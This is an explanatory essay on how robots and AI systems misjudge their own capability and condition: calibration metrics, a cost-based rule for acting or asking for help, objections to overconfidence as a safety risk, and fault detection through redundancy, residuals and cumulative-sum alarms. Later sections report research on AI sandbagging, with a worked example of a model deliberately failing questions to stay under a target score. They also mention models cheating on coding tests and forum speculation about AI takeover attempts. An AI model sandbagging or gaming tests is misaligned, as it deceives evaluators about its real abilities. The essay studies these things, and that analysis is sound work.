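# Whether machines that misjudge their own abilities and condition are a safety problem

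## What a machine can be wrong about when it judges itself

Machine self-assessment is when a robot, vehicle or piece of software estimates how well it can do a task and whether its own parts are working. A computer does a simple form of this when it checks its memory at startup, as does a delivery robot when it computes, before leaving the depot, whether its battery will last the trip. Specialists in fault-tolerant computing study self-assessment as error detection, roboticists as proficiency or competency, and statisticians as calibration. It matters for safety because machines act on these estimates, often near people, and an estimate can be wrong without any sign of it inside the machine.

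### Capability, condition and the world

An autonomous machine can be wrong about its capability, its condition or the world outside it. Its capability is what it can do, and how often it succeeds, under specified circumstances. Its condition is the present state of its sensors, actuators (the motors and other parts that move things), body, energy supply and software. The world is everything else, such as the floor, the weight of a pot or the person in a chair.

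The words "in stated conditions" matter because they make a claim about ability easier to test. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, contrast two descriptions of a delivery drone. The first is that it can make long flights with heavy packages in rough weather. The second is that it can fly 5 miles with a 2 kg payload, at 25 knots, below 500 feet, in winds under 10 knots. A day of test flights could refute the second description, but it is hard to see what would refute the first.

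Suppose a household robot carries a pot of soup from the stove to a table where an old man is sitting. A force sensor in its wrist weighs whatever the hand lifts, but the sensor's cable has chafed, and the reading is 1 kg too low whenever the wrist bends. The pot weighs 3 kg and the program records 2 kg. Nothing in the software marks the reading as doubtful, so the robot treats a damaged sensor as sound and is wrong about its own condition. It is also wrong about the world, because it records a full pot as partly full. The program then looks up its success rate for 2 kg loads, which is 90%, and sets grip and speed to match. With those settings, a 3 kg pot arrives safely 60% of the time, so the robot also overestimates its capability by 30 percentage points. Replacing the cable would correct all three errors more directly than retraining the carrying routine.

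These errors can occur separately. A robot in perfect working order can misjudge a pot because the lid hides the soup, or misjudge its own skill because it has never crossed a wet floor. But an error about its condition can easily cause others, since everything the software computes about the pot or the task depends on parts whose state it has to assume. Israelsen and colleagues define the "agent" as only the algorithms, models and data, and treat the limits of the hardware as part of the context in which the agent works. This is a fair description even for a robot, because the software has access to the wrist only through signals, just as it does to the pot.

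### Estimates, stated and implied

A self-assessment is any estimate a system computes of its own capability or condition. Some are explicit. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) describes a program that predicts a range for how much time, or some other resource, a job could take, with a probability for each amount. The program adds up the probabilities of the amounts within a set limit to get the robot's stated chance of success. If that chance is above 0.5, the program predicts that the job will succeed.

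Most machines compute nothing of the kind and simply proceed. Their self-assessment is implicit, and an observer can put a number on it. Let a completed delivery be worth B and a failed one cost C. Proceeding with probability of success p makes sense only if

$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If spilling the soup is nine times as bad as delivering it is good, setting off with the pot amounts to a claim that the robot has a more than 90% chance of delivering it without a spill. An observer calculates this figure, and the robot need not have it stored in memory. In a sense, the designers made the claim when they built a robot that always sets off.

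Self-assessment, as used here, does not assume consciousness; a phone's battery indicator is an example. *Competence awareness* is a common label for it in the literature. *Competence Awareness for Humans and Machines* (2024), a survey that compares machine methods with the psychology of human competence, concludes that the measures current learning algorithms compute lack the range and complexity of human ones.

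### From fault to failure, and from failure to harm

The vocabulary for what goes wrong inside a machine comes from dependability engineering, which studies how a computing system can deliver a service that people are justified in trusting. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

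The soup robot illustrates the whole chain from fault to error to failure. Its chafed cable is the fault, which lies dormant as long as the wrist stays straight. When the wrist bends, the fault becomes active and a false weight enters memory. That false weight is the error. If the soup ends up on the floor, the robot has failed. Many errors never cause a failure. The program may overwrite the number before using it, or the robot may have some redundancy, meaning another way to determine the same quantity, such as a second sensor.

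The same terms apply at each level of the machine. The sensor's job is to deliver a correct weight, so the false reading is a failure of the sensor and an external fault for the arm's controller. Avižienis and colleagues also count design mistakes, wrong settings and cosmic rays as faults. To describe a robot's condition, it is usually enough to use "fault" in the narrower sense of a defect in a component, such as a biased sensor or a jammed motor.

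A machine can misjudge itself without hurting anyone. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, and a risk as a combination of the probability and the degree of such injury or damage. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which standards committees follow when they write about safety, uses the broader term "harm", which covers injury or damage to people's health and damage to property or the environment. This is the 2014 wording, as reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's entry *Harm*. The 1999 edition, which Electropedia's *harm* (2013) still follows, used "physical injury", so the newer wording arguably covers more.

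Hot soup is a hazard even when the robot works perfectly. Spilling it is a failure, which does little harm on an empty kitchen floor but does harm if the soup scalds someone's hand. A false self-assessment comes earlier in the chain than the hazard, the failure or the harm. It is what engineers call an error, meaning an incorrect part of the machine's state, and it adds to the risk by making the hazard more likely to cause an injury.

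How much that matters depends on the stakes. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor when its harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic when the harm is orders of magnitude larger. If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, the inequality above requires a probability of success above 99.9% before the robot should move. At those stakes, overestimating the probability by one percentage point can make a wrong decision to move look right.

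### Calibration and discrimination

Overconfidence is a stated or implied probability of success above the actual rate of success. If the soup robot reports 90% before each of 100 deliveries and completes 60, it is overconfident by 30 points. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When the probabilities vary from task to task, the usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Cao and colleagues compute it by sorting predictions into ten bins of equal width, from 0 to 1:

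$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{i}\alpha_i\,|A_i-B_i|$$

Here α is the share of predictions that fall in a bin, A is their average predicted probability, and B is the fraction of them that came true. All the soup robot's predictions fall in one bin, so its ECE is |0.9 − 0.6| = 0.30.

Now take a robot that reports 60% before every task and completes 60 of 100. Its ECE is zero; it is perfectly calibrated. It also gives no help at all in deciding which task to refuse, because the tasks that will fail carry the same number as the tasks that will succeed. What it lacks is discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the tasks that succeed than to those that fail. The standard measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots, for every possible cut-off, the share of successes that pass the cut-off against the share of failures that pass it. The area beneath it equals the chance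 that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(p_{s}>p_{f})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{s}=p_{f})$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A third measure, the Brier score, is the mean squared distance between each probability p and its outcome o, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better:

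$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(p_j-o_j)^2$$

Four hypothetical robots show how the measures can give different results. Each would complete 60 of the same 100 tasks if it tried them all, and each refuses any task it thinks it has less than an 80% chance of completing. Robots C and D sort the tasks into the same two groups, and each would complete 54 of the 60 tasks in one group and 6 of the 40 in the other.

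| Robot | Probability it reports | ECE | AUC | Brier | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for every task | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 | Tries 100, fails 40 |
| B | 60% for every task | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | Tries none |
| C | 90% for the 60 tasks, 15% for the 40 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.105 | Tries 60, fails 6 |
| D | 99% for the 60 tasks, 85% for the 40 | 0.33 | 0.875 | 0.31 | Tries 100, fails 40 |

Robot B is useless at a threshold of 80% and, at a threshold of 50%, would fail exactly as often as A. Still, an owner who cannot accept 40 spills in 100 can learn from its accurate estimate of 60% not to use the robot. Robot D ranks the tasks as well as C does but spills as much soup as A, because both its estimates are above the threshold. The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to rank tasks, and so rates B above D, although D's estimates hold more useful information. Anyone with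 a record of D's past results could turn it into robot C by relabelling its 99% as 90% and its 85% as 15%, but no relabelling could do this for B, which gives 60% for every task.

Robots show the same pattern. Cao and colleagues tested a simulated robot finding its way to a charger and a Sawyer robot arm arranging nine blocks on a table. In the navigation task, the original self-assessment had an ECE of 9.2% and an AUC of 0.916. Two standard corrections, which fit a curve from stated probabilities to actual outcomes, reduced the ECE to 0.7% and 1.3%. The AUC barely changed, to 0.911 and 0.918, because it depends only on the order of the predictions, which both corrections preserve. Giving the original program more training data raised the AUC to 0.985 but reduced the ECE only to 3.9%. For the arm, extra data reduced the ECE from 24.4% to 17.1% and raised the AUC from 0.774 to 0.886. These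 are only two test beds, one of them a simulation, but the reason for the pattern is arithmetical and should hold elsewhere. A record of past results can be enough to calibrate a machine's predictions, but discrimination requires information about the particular task.

Both figures describe a particular machine doing particular tasks. The soup robot's 90% was well calibrated while the cable was intact. Researchers measure overconfidence in software agents with the same formulas, and there too a score from one set of jobs may not carry over to another.

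### Ignorance that the machine registers

Robot B's 60% estimate of success means that its own state records a 40% chance of failure. Robot A fails just as often when it tries everything, but it records only a 10% chance of failure, and nothing in the machine represents the other 30 percentage points.

A system registers its ignorance when it represents a gap in its knowledge in a form that its decisions can use, such as a low probability, a wide margin of error, or a flag on a missing reading. Avižienis and colleagues draw a similar distinction in dependability engineering. They call an error detected if a message or signal indicates it, and latent if it is present but not indicated. They distinguish signalled from unsignalled failures in the same way, and point out that the detecting mechanism can itself go wrong, by raising a false alarm or by giving no signal when there is a real loss.

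Avižienis and colleagues' account of fault masking shows how a machine can be unaware of damage because it still performs well. A robot might have three wrist sensors and always use the middle reading. If one sensor dies and sticks at zero, the middle reading is still about right, so the robot judges the pot's weight correctly and carries it as well as ever. But it has lost its protection against the next fault, and unless something also checks the sensors one by one, it has no record of the loss. For this reason, they note, practical systems generally combine masking with error detection.

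Some gaps in a machine's knowledge will go undetected whatever its designers do. Israelsen and colleagues divide the influences on a machine's performance into those its designers considered and those they did not. Their example is a self-driving doughnut truck that relies on roadside sensors to avoid a gang of thieves. The designers model the roads and the gang's typical behaviour, but may never consider how unusual weather affects the sensors. One remedy is to list every assumption and have the machine check each one as it works. But the list can be enormous, and Israelsen and colleagues warn that the checking could take more computation than the task itself.

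The safety question is mainly about this kind of unregistered ignorance. When a robot registers that the pot's weight is uncertain, its program can slow the arm, ask for help or put the pot down. If the robot doesn't register the chafed cable, a rule such as "stop when unsure" is never triggered, and the old man at the table sees the robot moving as usual. To register the problem, the robot needs evidence that does not pass through the bad cable. A camera might show how full the pot is. The program might compare the wrist's reading with the one a model of the arm predicts (engineers call the difference a residual), or consult a self-model, an internal model of the robot's body and how that body moves. Such checks also raise false alarms, and a robot that stops at every bend of the wrist can't serve the soup.

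## The argument that confident error about oneself is a safety problem

The robot with the chafed cable endangers the old man at the table only if several things are true together. The general argument has four premises:

1. Whether a system acts, stops or asks for help depends on its self-assessment.
2. Overconfidence makes it act where it is likely to fail.
3. The same error silences safeguards that wait for the system's own report.
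4. Some of those actions can injure people.

The conclusion covers only machines for which the premises hold. A chess program can be wildly wrong about its own strength without hurting anyone.

### What would show each premise false

An engineer could test whether behaviour depends on self-assessment by changing only the machine's estimate, while keeping the task and surroundings the same, and watching what it does. If the soup robot sets off whether the estimate in its memory is 30% or 95%, the premise is false for that robot, and a better estimate would make nobody safer until someone connected it to the decision. The evidence mostly supports the premise for language models, the programs behind chatbots and many software agents. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models coding jobs with a penalty for failure and found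 their choices roughly rational given the chances of success they reported. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report on the forum LessWrong, also found that recent models can make decisions based on confidence in their own knowledge. A match between reported numbers and choices is weaker evidence than the engineer's test, because something else, such as how hard the job looks, could explain both. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's reported confidence may differ from whatever guides its decisions.

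In the premise about overconfidence, "likely to fail" has to mean "too likely to fail, given what is at stake". A robot with a 70% chance of delivering the soup is likely to succeed, but a 30% chance of spilling it may be far too high if the soup is boiling. The premise would be false if, given the same work, overconfident machines failed no more often than ones that judge themselves accurately. That could happen if the overconfident ones overestimated themselves only on tasks they ought to attempt anyway.

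Whether a robot's self-assessment is accurate also depends on who defines success. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023) argue in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* that, to assess itself, a robot needs a set of decision-making algorithms that could do the task, a standard for acceptable performance, and an estimate of its performance to compare with that standard. They take the standard as given and work on the estimate. But if the soup robot's standard is only that the pot reaches the table, it can splash the old man's sleeve and record a success. Its estimates would then be overconfident by the old man's standard, even if they were accurate by its own.

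The premise about safeguards depends on how engineers combine layers of protection. Suppose a care home tells its robot to call a nurse whenever its estimated chance of success is below 80%, and the manager counts this as a second line of defence. If the robot wrongly decides to set off in one delivery out of 10, and the call independently fails one time in 10, both would fail in one delivery out of 100. But the call and the decision to set off use the same estimate. When that estimate is too high, the robot sets off without calling the nurse, so the rate at which both fail may be close to one in 10.

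Some outside safeguards, such as a fence or a nurse who happens to be watching, don't depend on the machine's estimate of its chances. If these caught every bad attempt, the machine wouldn't need self-knowledge to be safe. To test the premise that a particular safeguard does depend on the machine's estimate, an investigator could count how often it was triggered in a log of failures. The premise is false if the safeguard was triggered as often before failures the machine had rated unlikely as before those it had rated likely. In that case, overconfidence could still cause accidents, but the existing safeguards would have a fair chance of preventing them.

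The premise about injury is false for any machine that cannot cause harm. It is true for cars, as in 2023, when a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. For software agents, it depends on what people connect them to. Cao and colleagues put safety first among their reasons for self-assessment. They say a robot should identify when it will fail, is failing or has failed, but they give no accident figures to support this requirement.

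### When the error changes the decision

How much overconfidence matters depends on the stakes. Let a success be worth B, let a failure cost H, and let asking for help cost c, all in the same units. An attempt with probability of success p has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)H, and asking has a value of −c. The attempt is the better choice when

$$pB-(1-p)H>-c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{H-c}{B+H}.$$

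When c = 0, this is the earlier rule for setting off with the pot, where staying put carried no penalty. In *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, a companion post to their paper, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) use that rule to decide which jobs an agent should accept. The term c is the burden of the interruption minus the value of whatever the helper gets done. If the nurse carries the soup herself and doesn't mind, c could be negative, which would raise the threshold.

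The first example is hot soup, with B = 1, H = 20 and c = 1, which gives a threshold of 19/21, or about 0.90. A robot that estimates its chance of success at 0.95, when its true chance is 0.70, makes the attempt, and the expected value is 0.70 − 0.30 × 20 = −5.3. Asking would have had a value of −1, so the error loses 4.3 per delivery on average.

The robot's own estimate gives the attempt an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05, a slight loss. It goes ahead because asking for help carries a larger penalty. If asking carried no penalty, the robot would attempt the task only when its estimated chance of success was above 20/21, or about 0.952, so it would have asked despite its wrong estimate. Reducing the penalty for asking could therefore prevent some bad attempts that look like the result of overconfidence.

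Now suppose the robot is carrying bread, with H = 1 and c = 0.2. The threshold falls to 0.8/2 = 0.40. The true chance of 0.70 and the robot's estimate of 0.95 are both above it, so overestimating by 25 percentage points doesn't change the robot's choice. The attempt is worth 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 on average, against −0.2 for asking.

In general, if t is the threshold, attempting is better than asking by (B + H)(p − t), where p is the true probability. An error matters only when the estimate and the truth fall on opposite sides of t, and it then costs

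$$(B+H)\,|p-t|.$$

This formula does not include the size of the estimate. With the hot soup, a robot that estimates 0.91 and one that estimates 0.999 both lose 4.3 per delivery, although the second is much worse calibrated. At higher stakes, a tiny error can cause a large loss. With H = 1,000 and c = 1, the threshold is about 0.998. A robot with a true chance of 0.99 and an estimate of 0.999 is off by less than one percentage point, but it loses about 8 more per attempt than it would by asking, nearly twice the loss from the 25-point error with the soup.

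So average calibration error alone is a poor guide to danger. A tester also needs to know the stakes, and how often the estimate and the truth fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The rule is also limited because it measures the harm of a scald in bowls of soup. Someone who thinks no number of meals is worth a serious burn would make H enormous, which pushes the threshold towards 1, or would forbid the robot to carry boiling liquids.

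### Whether better machines will outgrow the problem

Making a robot more proficient would prevent some of the errors that overconfidence causes, so perhaps engineers should do that instead of improving its self-assessment. If the robot's true chance of success were 0.96 for every pot of hot soup, overestimating it could not cause a wrong attempt, because an accurate robot would also attempt every pot. Cao and colleagues concede that their self-assessment method takes effort that could have gone into making the robot more proficient. But owners tend to give a better robot harder work, and some of that work has higher stakes. A 0.96 chance of success is high enough for soup but would be well short of the 0.998 threshold.

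Another version of the objection is that self-assessment improves as machines become more capable. The evidence was mixed as of late 2025. Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger language models were mostly no better at telling which coding tasks they could do, though the Claude models improved. They tested models dating up to autumn 2025 and warn that calibration could improve rapidly.

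In the LessWrong thread *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua claims that overconfidence in early transformative AIs, the first systems powerful enough to reshape society, is a neglected danger. Even without bad intentions, such systems might build a technology or design new institutions that seem safe but turn out to be disastrous. A commenter identified only as JG disagrees. JG argues that any agent capable enough to threaten the world would notice after a few mistakes that it was overconfident, and could easily correct this by lowering its estimates.

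Lowering every estimate fixes calibration but not discrimination. If a soup robot reported 0.70 for every pot instead of 0.95, it would ask for help every time, and the old man's family might soon find it of little use.

Another commenter, FS, replies that an agent can't correct its estimates until it finds out how past ones turned out. FS expects the first dangerous AIs to remain worse calibrated than people where this information is hard for the AI to get, where humans are quicker to spot a type of question that the AI gets wrong, and where the AI never made the effort to check. FS guesses that the first such systems have a "maybe 30%" chance of being much worse than humans at learning from mistakes.

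FS also argues that an agent can be dangerous without being generally competent. Its example is an agent that can build an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, and is confidently wrong that building one would achieve its goals. The agent has to estimate both whether it can build the system and whether the system will do what it wanted, and its skill at building is little evidence that the system will do so. Simpler machines can have the same problem. A drilling robot may make a straight hole in 99 walls out of 100 and have no data on where the gas pipes run.

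JG accepts that capable agents may predict badly where data are scarce, but distinguishes this from general overconfidence. An AI that was wrong everywhere would also make slower progress in research, because it would keep pursuing approaches that don't work. This is a reasonable objection to Hua's broader claim, but a much weaker one to the four-premise argument, which requires only one task on which the estimate and the truth fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The highest-stakes tasks are also often ones that a machine has rarely or never tried, so it has little feedback to learn from.

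AI companies may also not make the correction, since, as Hua points out, they do not always fix problems that look easy to fix. One commenter in the thread suggests that training may produce overconfidence. If a training method rewards every step of a successful run without working out which steps helped, the model may learn to treat all its actions as right. Another commenter worries that a company might retrain a model that advises a halt until it agrees to continue. These are conjectures, and the thread contains no measurements to support them, but they show why a more capable model need not be better at assessing itself.

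### Harm from underconfidence

A robot that underrates itself can make wrong decisions too. Swapping the two figures in the hot soup example makes the true chance of success 0.95 and the robot's estimate 0.70. The estimate is below the threshold of about 0.90, so the robot asks for help, which is worth −1. An attempt would have been worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05, so the error loses 0.95. An overestimate of the same size lost 4.3, about four and a half times as much.

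The difference comes from the stakes. Underconfidence loses at most B + c in one decision, when the robot asks for help with a task it would certainly have completed. Overconfidence loses at most H − c, when the robot attempts a task it was certain to fail. For the soup, these limits are 2 and 19. Still, five needless requests for help lose more in total than one bad attempt, and an underconfident robot may make five in a morning. People who get too many needless requests may also stop answering them.

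Asking for help is sometimes dangerous. Suppose a robot is lifting a woman out of a bath when its estimate of success drops, and the nearest helper is ten minutes away. Leaving her half lifted might have a value of −15. With B = 1 and H = 20 as before, the threshold for continuing becomes 5/21, or about 0.24. If the robot's true chance of finishing the lift is 0.70 but its estimate is 0.20, it stops and waits, for a value of −15, when continuing would have had an expected value of −5.3. The underestimate loses 9.7, more than twice as much as the overestimate with the soup.

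The objection is therefore correct, and it extends the argument to underconfidence. Confident error in either direction is a safety problem when it leads a machine to wrongly act or wrongly pause. Overconfidence is worse when a failed attempt does much more harm than a pause, as with most household robots handling hot or heavy things. Underconfidence may be worse for a car stopped in a fast lane or a robot halfway through a lift.

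A machine with accurate estimates can still ask too often if its threshold is too high. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* reports that individual language models differ in their decision thresholds and tend towards over- or underconfident behaviour. Barkan and colleagues found that many large models were risk-averse, so a modest drop in their stated confidence led them to turn down many more jobs. Correcting such a system's estimates without checking its threshold could leave it too timid to be useful.

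### Whether overconfident systems fail early and visibly

A soup-delivery robot that succeeds 70% of the time and attempts every delivery has a 97% chance of spilling at least once in its first 10. Its owner will notice and stop trusting it with the job. One might conclude that overconfidence is easy to detect, and that faults stay hidden in a machine that judges well when to act.

Testing works for large errors on frequent tasks, where the first failures do little harm. It works badly at high stakes, where the first visible failure may be a scald. In the example where failure means a loss of 1,000, the robot with a true success rate of 0.99 has a 37% chance of completing 100 test deliveries without a failure. To be 95% confident that its success rate is above the threshold of 0.998, a tester would need about 1,500 deliveries in a row with no failures. Testing also assumes that the machine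 stays the same. The soup robot could pass every test while its cable was sound and become overconfident six months later, when the cable wore through.

Some people extend this claim to advanced AI, using the term "warning shot" for a limited failure that alerts people before a much worse one. A commenter in Hua's thread argues that overconfident AIs are less capable because they start plans that are disastrous for themselves, and so expects the first AIs that try to seize power to "fail partway through their takeover attempts".

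People disagree about how much warning this would give. In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, another LessWrong discussion, one participant sees only a narrow range of ability between an AI too weak to do frightening damage and one too capable to fail. Another replies that the range may be narrow for taking over a country but is much wider for killing many people or scaring the public. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that warnings are unlikely to be clear. It cites existing signs, such as AI models cheating on coding problems, that are obvious only to people who know where to look.

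Hua also objects on moral grounds, finding it suspicious to withhold a safety measure because the small catastrophes it prevents might have taught people something. Researchers can look for dangerous tendencies in experiments where nobody dies. Another commenter agrees that nobody should withhold a measure known to save lives, but thinks it fair to ask whether years spent on a new line of research will merely hide a deeper problem. The decision rule roughly settles the ordinary cases. When failures are frequent and do little harm, letting a machine fail in a test hall is an excellent way to find its overconfidence, but a nursing home is a poor place to do this.

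### When better self-knowledge adds danger

The remaining objection is the hardest to answer because it follows from the usefulness of self-knowledge. A machine that can predict its failures is better at whatever it is doing, including harmful tasks. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a user who instructs an AI agent to carry out a cyberattack. A failed step can lead to detection, so an agent that predicts its failures is more useful to the attacker.

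In their companion post, Barkan and colleagues calculate how much overconfidence limits an agent's ability to acquire resources. The agent is offered jobs, half of which it can do, and gains 1 for each success and loses 1 for each failure. With perfect self-knowledge it would accept only the jobs it could do and gain 0.5 per offer on average. Going by its own estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 would accept every job, fail at half of them, and gain nothing overall. But a user with a record of its past results could tell it to accept only jobs for which it reports a chance of success above 97%, and they calculate that it would then gain about 0.1 per offer. That is only a fifth of the maximum, because the correction removes the overconfidence but doesn't make the model any better at telling which jobs it can do. Even with the correction, the models they tested beat chance only when the jobs were moderately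 difficult for them.

Overconfidence also makes it harder for a model to sandbag, which means deliberately scoring below its true ability on a test, for instance to stay under a regulatory limit. Suppose a model aims for a score of 50% and estimates that it has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, when the true chance is 70%. It would try on about 53% of the questions and fail the rest on purpose, since 0.53 × 0.95 is about 0.50. Its actual score would be 0.53 × 0.70, or about 37%.

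Barkan and colleagues simulated this using the confidence that real models had reported on a coding test. Claude Opus 4, aiming for GPT-4.1's score, would have scored below the much weaker GPT-4o mini, which could alert an evaluator. But the Claude models came closer to their targets with each generation. The protection also disappears on any test that a model can solve completely, so Barkan and colleagues recommend that regulators include extremely difficult questions. More generally, an AI that misjudges its own abilities is more likely to get caught when it tries to evade human oversight.

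The decision rule supports the objection because B, H and c are the values of whoever makes the decision. For a fraudster's agent, B is the stolen money and H is the harm to the fraudster of getting caught. A more accurate estimate of p helps the agent get more of what it or its user wants, and whether that is good for anyone else depends on the goal. So better self-assessment does not make every system safer.

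Overconfidence is a fragile defence against misuse, though. The 97% rule removes part of it without any change to the model, and future training may remove more. Leaving it in place would also mean accepting wrong attempts from every machine used legitimately, in the hope of hampering the few that are misused. The objection is also much weaker against knowledge of a machine's condition than against knowledge of its capability. An agent that can tell which attacks will succeed is very useful to a criminal, but it is hard to see what a criminal would gain from a care robot that can tell when its wrist sensor reads 1 kg too low.

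## How a machine detects its own faults

A care robot can detect that its wrist sensor reads 1 kg too low only by comparing the reading with something else. More generally, Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1983) state in *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems* that all failure detection relies, explicitly or implicitly, on redundancy. That redundancy can come from a duplicate sensor or from a physical law, such as the one that relates the current in a shoulder motor to the weight in the hand.

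*Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization*, Beard's 1971 doctoral thesis at MIT, laid much of the groundwork for the method engineers still use. The machine predicts each sensor reading from a model, subtracts the prediction from the reading, and checks whether the difference is too large to be noise. If it is, the machine works out which part is responsible and changes how it operates.

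### What faults look like in the data

| Fault | What happens | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor bias | A constant error adds to every reading | Readings follow the true value at a fixed distance |
| Sensor drift | The error grows slowly | Any short stretch looks normal, but the gap widens over hours |
| Stuck sensor | The output freezes | One number repeats, without noise, while the machine moves |
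| Saturation | The true value leaves the sensor's range | Readings go flat at the maximum or minimum, then recover |
| Dropout | Readings fail to arrive | Gaps, zeros or old time stamps |
| Loss of force | A motor delivers only part of what the controller commands | Commands are larger than the motion should need |
| Jam | A part can't move | Torque rises and position hardly changes |
| Runaway | A motor moves without a command, or against it | Motion continues after the command drops to zero |

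Several of these traces are easy to miss. Noise makes the last digits of a healthy sensor's reading flicker, so a perfectly steady reading from a moving arm is suspicious. But a wrist sensor stuck at 3 kg still gives the correct weight while the arm holds a 3 kg pot. Saturation ends by itself, so a sensor may pass its next test after the program has already used the false readings. This happened on Schiaparelli, a European lander that crashed on Mars in 2016.

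Some signs of a fault also appear in normal operation. *Physical AI* (2026) gives rising torque with little movement as a possible sign of a jam, but a robot tightening a cap should meet resistance. The same resistance before the threads engage may well indicate a fault. A check therefore has to account for what the robot is doing.

The size of an error is a poor guide to how much harm it does. In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) simulated a four-legged robot and added 0.3 radians per second (about 17 degrees per second) to the reading from its gyroscope, which measures how fast it turns. The robot failed to walk as commanded in all 16 trials. With some faults in its foot-contact sensors, it walked as commanded about as often as with no faults.

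### Voting among sensors

The most direct comparison uses duplicate sensors. If two wrist sensors disagree, something is wrong, but the program can't determine which reading to use. With three, it can use the middle reading, as in the earlier example of fault masking, and flag the sensor that disagrees with the other two. Beard calls this a "majority rule" decision. It doesn't require a model of the arm or the pot, so modeling errors can't affect it, but the robot has to carry three of each sensor.

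Beard looked for more efficient arrangements. Three gyroscopes at right angles measure how a body rotates in three dimensions. A fourth gyroscope parallel to one of them can replace only that one, but a fourth set at a slant measures part of the rotation about every axis, so it can replace any of the three.

The slanted arrangement takes more computation, and four gyroscopes can't identify which one is faulty, as a voting trio can. Four readings of three unknown rates leave one extra equation for checking whether the readings agree. When that equation doesn't hold, one of the gyroscopes is wrong, but it could be any of the four. A fifth gyroscope at another slant adds a second equation. A single faulty gyroscope can then be identified by the ratio of the errors in the two equations, which is different for each gyroscope.

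### A model in place of a spare

Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems*, a review of the field, call extra sensors hardware redundancy and a mathematical model analytical redundancy. One of their examples is a system whose input u and output y obey dy/dt + y = u. Suppose the system is a motor, where u is the command and y is the speed. The residual is

$$r=\frac{dy}{dt}+y-u$$

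The residual is zero for any command, as long as the motor and its speed sensor work. At a command of 10, the motor settles at a speed of 10. If the sensor develops a bias of −2, it reads 8, and the residual is 8 − 10 = −2. The machine can therefore detect the sensor fault without a second speed sensor.

Sheikhi and colleagues require a good residual to stay at zero in a healthy machine, whatever the outside disturbances, and to react to a fault even when disturbances are present. Designers try to achieve this by combining readings so that the disturbance cancels out.

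For a machine with many moving parts, the program runs a simulation alongside the real thing and keeps correcting it with the readings. Beard's version, slightly rearranged, is

$$\dot z = Az + Bu + D\,(y-Cz)$$

Here z is the simulated state, such as the positions and speeds of the joints. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, B describes how each actuator changes it, and C describes which quantity each sensor measures. The expected readings are Cz, so the residual is y − Cz, and D sets how strongly the residual corrects the simulation.

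Using a model to detect faults reduces the hardware a machine needs, but it often works only after a fault has affected the machine's motion. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) describes a four-rotor drone that also measures the speed of each motor. In simulation, this check detected a failed rotor in 0.028 seconds, compared with 0.225 seconds for an earlier method, which is a long delay for a drone with three working rotors. Neither method gave false alarms or missed a failure.

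### Where to set the alarm

Real residuals are never exactly zero, because sensors are noisy. Suppose the soup robot estimates the pot's weight from its shoulder motor and subtracts this estimate from the wrist reading 100 times a second. When everything works, the residual is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 kg. The chafed cable then adds a bias of −1 kg, or two standard deviations.

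With a limit of three standard deviations, or 1.5 kg in either direction, noise in a healthy machine sets off a false alarm in 0.27% of samples. At 100 samples a second, that is one every 3.7 seconds on average. The limit also misses the bad cable in about 84% of samples. The average residual is then −1 kg, so noise must push it down by another standard deviation to pass −1.5 kg, which happens 16% of the time. A higher limit would mean fewer false alarms but more missed faults.

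A better test uses the fact that a bias persists while noise averages out. Let x be the residual in standard deviations, with its sign reversed so that a low wrist reading counts as positive. After each sample k, the program updates a cumulative sum S, starting from zero:

$$S_k=\max(0,\;S_{k-1}+x_k-1)$$

The detector raises an alarm when the running sum S exceeds 5. Subtracting an allowance of 1 from each x pulls the sum back towards zero while the sensor is healthy. With the bad cable, x averages 2, so the sum grows by about 1 per sample and passes 5 after about six samples. Noise from a healthy sensor causes a false alarm about once in 100,000 samples, or once every 17 minutes.

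The improvement is fewer false alarms. The simple limit also catches the bad cable after about six samples on average, but it gives a false alarm every 370 samples. An engineer watching only for low readings could reduce that to one in 100,000 by widening the limit to about 4.3 standard deviations, but finding the bad cable would then take about 85 samples.

One false alarm every 17 minutes is still too many for a nursing home. Raising the limit on the sum from 5 to 10 would delay detection to about 11 samples, or a ninth of a second, but would increase the calculated time between false alarms to about nine months. The actual time would probably be shorter, because the calculation assumes independent, normally distributed noise, and real noise often comes in bursts.

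The allowance also determines which faults the sum can detect quickly. With the limit at 5, a bias of half a standard deviation would take over 900 samples to detect. To detect a bias in the other direction, the program needs a second sum, which roughly doubles the number of false alarms.

### Testing a Kalman filter's errors
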